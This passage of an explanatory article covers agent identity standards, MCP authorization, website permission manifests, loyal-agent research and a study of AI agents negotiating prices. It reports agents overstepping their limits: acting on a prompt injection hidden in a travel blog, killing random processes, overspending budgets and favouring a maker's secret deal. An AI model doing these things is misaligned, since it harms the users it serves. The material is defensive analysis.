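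NIST's work on agent identity was still at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session scheduled for November on NIST's next steps.

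The most concrete progress came in June, when the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two drafts from its AuthZEN working group. One lets a system return "not yet" with a list of what is missing. If Ana's agent found a $460 fare, the system would return a notice that the purchase needed her approval. Once she approved, it would check the rules again before allowing the sale. The other draft standardises how MCP tools specify the authorization checks they need. Both fit the white paper's recommendations, but AuthZEN was already working on related standards when the white paper appeared, so it would be wrong to credit South with the drafts.

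The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, was also still debating the subject. Its OAuth group met several times in September and October to review whether old assumptions still hold for agents, and Flanagan stressed that the proposals were not yet standards. In July the IETF had declined the request in Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) for a session on tracing what agents do, but one took place at a later meeting in San Francisco.

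Chains of agents remained a problem. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal from August, notes that common tokens still give an outside service no built-in way to verify that authority only shrank at each step. Other organisations also developed their own frameworks, including KYA-OS, described in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). This created some risk of the fragmentation that South and his co-authors had warned about.

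South's main contribution to this process was the white paper. The foundation's announcements about NIST and AuthZEN do not mention him, and the community group's listed chairs are two of his co-authors, Atul Tulshibagwale and Jeff Lombardo.

### Agents that misuse valid permissions

An agent with a valid credential can still make bad decisions. Suppose Ana's agent reads a travel blog that contains hidden instructions to buy a particular $399 ticket, and it obeys even though a similar ticket costs $250. This attack is called prompt injection. The airline sells the ticket because the tokens are genuine and the price is within the limit. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that websites can use the web's new identity systems to identify an agent but still need another way to decide whether to let it in.

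South and colleagues answer that firm limits reduce the damage even when an attacker has tricked the model. In this case Ana overpays by $149, but the attacker cannot empty her account. The identity company SpruceID makes the same argument, but it is not an independent source because Wayne Chang of SpruceID co-authored the personhood paper. The argument is sound for narrow permissions like Ana's but much weaker for an agent that can read all her email and send messages in her name, because that agent could do serious harm without exceeding its permissions.

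An attacker could also interfere earlier, by making the model write a more permissive rule for Ana to approve. South and colleagues list this as a new risk that their design creates. They suggest setting permissions separately from ordinary conversations with the agent, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

The credentials may also affect who pays for a mistake. Under agency law, a person can be responsible for a purchase if their representative reasonably appeared to have authority to make it. If the airline can read Ana's $400 limit, it will struggle to argue that a $460 purchase appeared authorized. But the token could count against her for the $399 ticket, because it is signed evidence that she allowed such a purchase. South and colleagues caution that it is uncertain how courts will apply these doctrines to AI agents.

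### The cost to privacy

OpenID Connect lets the identity provider see which services a person's agents use, and South and colleagues acknowledge that the provider could build detailed profiles from this. The provider can give each service a different pseudonym for Ana, which makes it harder for an airline and a hotel to link their records of her, but the provider can still see her use of both. Ana's device could instead present signed credentials to each service without involving the provider. South and colleagues consider this more private but harder to deploy, because OpenID Connect already has mature software for tasks such as cancelling access.

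Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, adds that agents can reveal more about a person than ordinary browsing does. Visits to airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip. Instructions to an agent might show that the person has a medical condition, has little money and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Flanagan also co-authored the personhood paper, so she is not a complete outsider.

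She argues that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. This is a good objection to requiring the user's identity in every case. A price-comparison site, unlike an airline, doesn't need its customer's name. South and colleagues' design partly allows for this, since it can also use personhood credentials.

Ana's delegation token has its own privacy problem, because it lets the airline see that she will pay up to $400, which a seller that adjusts its prices could exploit. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a fare is within her limit without revealing the limit, much as zkTax can prove that an income is above a threshold. South and his co-authors recommend proofs of this general kind in the white paper, but say that combining them with existing identity standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

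## Work at WorkOS, Stanford and Anthropic since 2025

South's research on agent identity led to his next job. Michael Grinich, the founder of WorkOS, came across the research and messaged him on Twitter, according to WorkOS's *The Future of Agent Identity Is Already Here* (2025). WorkOS sells login and security software to companies, including AI labs. South became its head of AI agents and MCP in April 2025, the month he defended his thesis. That July he spoke about agent safety at the United Nations' AI for Good event and helped launch security products for MCP.

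South moved to Anthropic in December 2025. AI Engineer's biography and his personal website, *AI Agents + MCP + Security*, both describe the job as work on MCP and agents, without giving a title or listing his duties. He has kept his research fellowship at Stanford, where he advises a consumer project called Loyal Agents. His profiles still listed both posts in late 2026.

### From a goat feeder to a company product

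At WorkOS, South worked on what an MCP connection needs before a company can rely on it. He explained this in a 2025 conference talk, *What does Enterprise Ready MCP mean?* His example was an imagined emotional-support chatbot for office workers, built around a public interface he had found that dispenses food to real goats on a livestream.

As long as the tool runs only on its developer's computer, it needs little security. Once colleagues start using it, they should have to log in, and only administrators should control how much the goats eat. If the developer opens it to the public and offers free credits, some people will create many accounts to collect them. South said that one AI company WorkOS worked with had found someone using its credits to write fan fiction, which was unrelated to the company's product.

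A large company will want more before it buys the service:

- Employees should be able to sign in with their usual work account.
- The IT department should be able to give people access when they join and withdraw it when they leave.
- Permissions should be narrow enough that someone who may feed the goats cannot also change the feeding limits.
- Logs should show who did what, so that staff can investigate when something goes wrong.
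- The company needs a way to stop employees from sending confidential data to outside servers.

Most business software has to meet these requirements, and South called them a well-worn path. He also thought most of the connections around an MCP server were straightforward to secure.

He thought three problems were still open: how an agent running in the background can log in when nobody is present, how it can find the right person to ask when it lacks information, and how one agent can pass limited permissions to another. He had already addressed the third in his work on delegation. South complained that with Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, people tell an agent what it may do "mostly in vibes" and trust the model to behave. A2A supported authentication and authorization from its launch, so his criticism applies to the permissions for a particular task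 rather than to the protocol's security in general.

He finished by ordering a shirt that was available only through MCP. He had connected the shop's MCP server to Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and buyers had to create an account. When he asked for a shirt, the assistant needed his address and size. The shop identified his account, checked that he was authorized and accepted the order. The demonstration showed that an authenticated purchase could work in an easy case. South was present throughout, there was only one seller, and the shirts were free to the audience, so it didn't test a spending limit or any of his three open problems.

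South gave a second talk that October, at the Enterprise Ready Conference. As WorkOS summarised it, agents are hard to manage because they sometimes act like users and sometimes like the accounts that companies give to software. They are also unpredictable. South said agents he used had shut down random processes while coding and filed incorrect invoices. A company may want to check an agent's work more closely than a person's, so it needs to know which of them approved an invoice.

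He mainly argued that companies need software suppliers to support the identity systems companies already use, and that they do not need a new kind of identity for agents. WorkOS, which had a product to sell, went further and told developers that the problem was "already solved". That is too strong. The OpenID Foundation white paper, which South edited and which came out the same month, treated agents that cross between organisations as an open problem.

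### How MCP authorization works

The current MCP specification dates from July 2026. Authorization is optional, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how it should work for servers that people reach over the web. The rules use OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0. They involve a client, which is the program that connects the AI system to the tool, the MCP server that provides the tool, and an authorization server that issues tokens. For the goat feeder, the process would run as follows:

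1. The client asks the MCP server to feed a goat, without a token. The server refuses. Its reply names the permission required, such as "goats:feed", and tells the client where to find the authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a web address. At that address is a file that describes the client.
3. The user's browser opens, and the user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server returns a short code.
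4. The client checks that the code came from the authorization server it expected, then exchanges the code for a token. To do this it must supply a secret that it created earlier, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it.
5. The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

If the agent later tries to change the feeding limits, the MCP server refuses again and specifies the extra permission required. The client can then ask the user to grant it. An agent can therefore start with few permissions and request more only when a task requires them.

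The check in step 5 limits the damage a dishonest server can do. If the goat feeder's operator tries to use the token to read the user's email through another MCP server, that server must reject the token. But the rules secure only one connection at a time, so they do not solve the problem of chains of agents. A permission such as "goats:feed" also contains no spending limit, so a developer who wanted a $400 cap like the one in South's delegation design would have to add it.

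Step 2 replaces dynamic client registration, a method South had criticised, in which each client registered itself automatically. He said in the goat talk that this flooded administrators' dashboards with new entries, and in October he warned that it made it hard for companies to control which AI applications could reach their data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team formally deprecated the method in July, though it still works with older systems. The team's announcement does not mention South, and other people had been working on the same problem.

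Another change closely resembles a future he described in the goat talk, in which companies use their ordinary login systems to give employees access to internal tools through MCP. In June 2026, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an extension for this purpose was stable. An administrator approves an MCP server once, and employees get access based on their groups. Anthropic describes its own version, which started with the identity provider Okta, in *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*.

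This makes access easier to grant and should make it easier to withdraw. But an employee's agent may start with access to many tools that the employee never individually approved. South has co-authored research on how data can leak between the MCP tools that an agent uses.

### Who governs the standard

In December 2025, the month South joined the company, Anthropic donated the MCP standard to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The fund's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the Model Context Protocol (2025) team said that MCP's maintainers would keep control of its technical direction.

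Anthropic therefore still has considerable influence over MCP through its staff. Since April 2026 the two lead maintainers have been David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol, and Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team credits Delimarsky with co-writing the authorization specification and adding the rule that ties each token to one server. Other companies also take part; Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, for example, joined the wider group of core maintainers at the same time.

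### Permissions set by websites

On a website without an MCP server, an agent has to click through pages as a person would. Many site owners block all such agents because they cannot tell useful ones from harmful ones. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposed that sites publish a file, called a manifest, listing what they allow agents to do. South is one of its 15 authors. Samuele Marro, who led the project, also worked with him on authenticated delegation, which uses tokens to record what the user allows an agent to do.

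The file is called agent-permissions.json and sits at a standard address on the site. It can contain three kinds of instruction:

- Resource rules cover particular parts of a page. A forum could let agents click its "Post" button up to 10 times an hour, or require a person to confirm before an agent follows a link.
- Action guidelines describe broader behaviour in ordinary language. For example, an agent might have to add "_bot" to its username, or avoid sending direct messages to anyone except administrators.
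- References to MCP servers and other interfaces tell the agent where it can do the same job without clicking through pages.

An agent's software reads the file, checks the resource rules before each click, and blocks any click they forbid, whatever the language model outputs. The action guidelines go into the model's prompt, so they work only if the model follows them. They also give a dishonest site another place to hide malicious instructions, and Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the text as untrusted.

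The file cannot stop an agent that ignores it, so the site has to detect and block that agent by other means. Marro and colleagues compare the manifest to robots.txt, the file websites have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Major search engines generally obey robots.txt, but many programs that collect data in bulk do not. Marro and colleagues expect commercial agents to comply because sites would then be less likely to block them.

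That is plausible for large companies with reputations to protect, but less so for someone who runs their own agent to buy scarce concert tickets and would gain by breaking the limit. Some violations would also be hard to detect, because a site can count clicks but usually cannot tell whether a person confirmed one. Marro and colleagues built a tool that writes manifests and a Python library that reads them, showing that the idea is technically simple. They did not measure how many sites or agents would use manifests.

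### Loyalty to the user

An agent can follow both the user's limits and the website's rules and still serve someone else's interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

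Loyal Agents, the project South advises, is trying to prevent this. It is a collaboration between Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the Innovation Lab of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Alex Pentland, South's doctoral supervisor, leads the research. The Stanford lab's *Loyal Agents* defines a loyal agent as one that acts transparently, securely and in the consumer's best interests. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* adds that such an agent would resist hidden kickbacks.

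The project applies two legal duties to AI agents. The duty of care requires someone to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and an agent that orders the wrong size by mistake may have breached it. The duty of loyalty requires someone to put the interests of the person or company they serve ahead of their own. An agent breaches this duty if it picks the $450 offer because of a secret deal.

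The team plans an open rating service that tests agents in simulated settings and uses language models to judge their behaviour. It is also working on authentication for agents and on a protocol that connects AI systems to stores of a user's personal information. In April 2026 Dazza Greenwood, who is part of the project, published *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing agents against legal standards.

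It will be harder to test whether an agent is loyal to its user than whether it kept to a spending limit. The $450 offer might have included faster delivery, so a log of the purchase would not be enough. A judge would also need to know what the user wanted, which offers the agent saw and whether the agent's maker had a deal with the seller.

### Agents that bargain with each other

Even a loyal agent can get its user a bad deal if it bargains badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when buyers and sellers both leave the bargaining to AI. Zhu was the lead author, and South was one of five co-authors.

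The team collected retail prices for 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and used 50 of them in the main experiment. They gave the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget, and told it to get the lowest price it could. The seller's agent also had the wholesale cost, which the team had estimated with GPT-4o. The two agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, while GPT-4o tracked the price and determined whether they had reached a deal.

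Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family played both roles against every model, including itself. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The 81 pairings, 50 products and five budgets make 20,250 negotiations.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which all of the pairings below had reached a deal:

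| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

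A weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. The paper describes the seller's loss as a fall in profit, but these percentages are changes in the sale price, so profit would fall by a larger percentage. A shop that buys an item for $80 and sells it for $100 makes $20. If its agent accepts 14% less, the shop makes only $6. The average price in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so homes affect these figures far more than electronics do.

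Some agents broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases. Weaker buyers with low budgets also sometimes kept haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named a final price.

When buyers had large budgets, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The largest average discount at any budget level was almost nine percentage points higher than the smallest. Part of that gap may come from the experiment's design, because a buyer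 with a low budget is supposed to accept only a heavily discounted price.

These results support South's case for having ordinary software enforce the budget. They also suggest that sellers' agents would exploit a spending limit they could read in a delegation token.

The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often the agents people use in late 2026 make mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models got better deals in both roles, which suggests that newer models would make fewer of these mistakes. But the bargaining would not necessarily be fairer, since a shopper using a small model on a phone could still face a merchant with a much stronger one.
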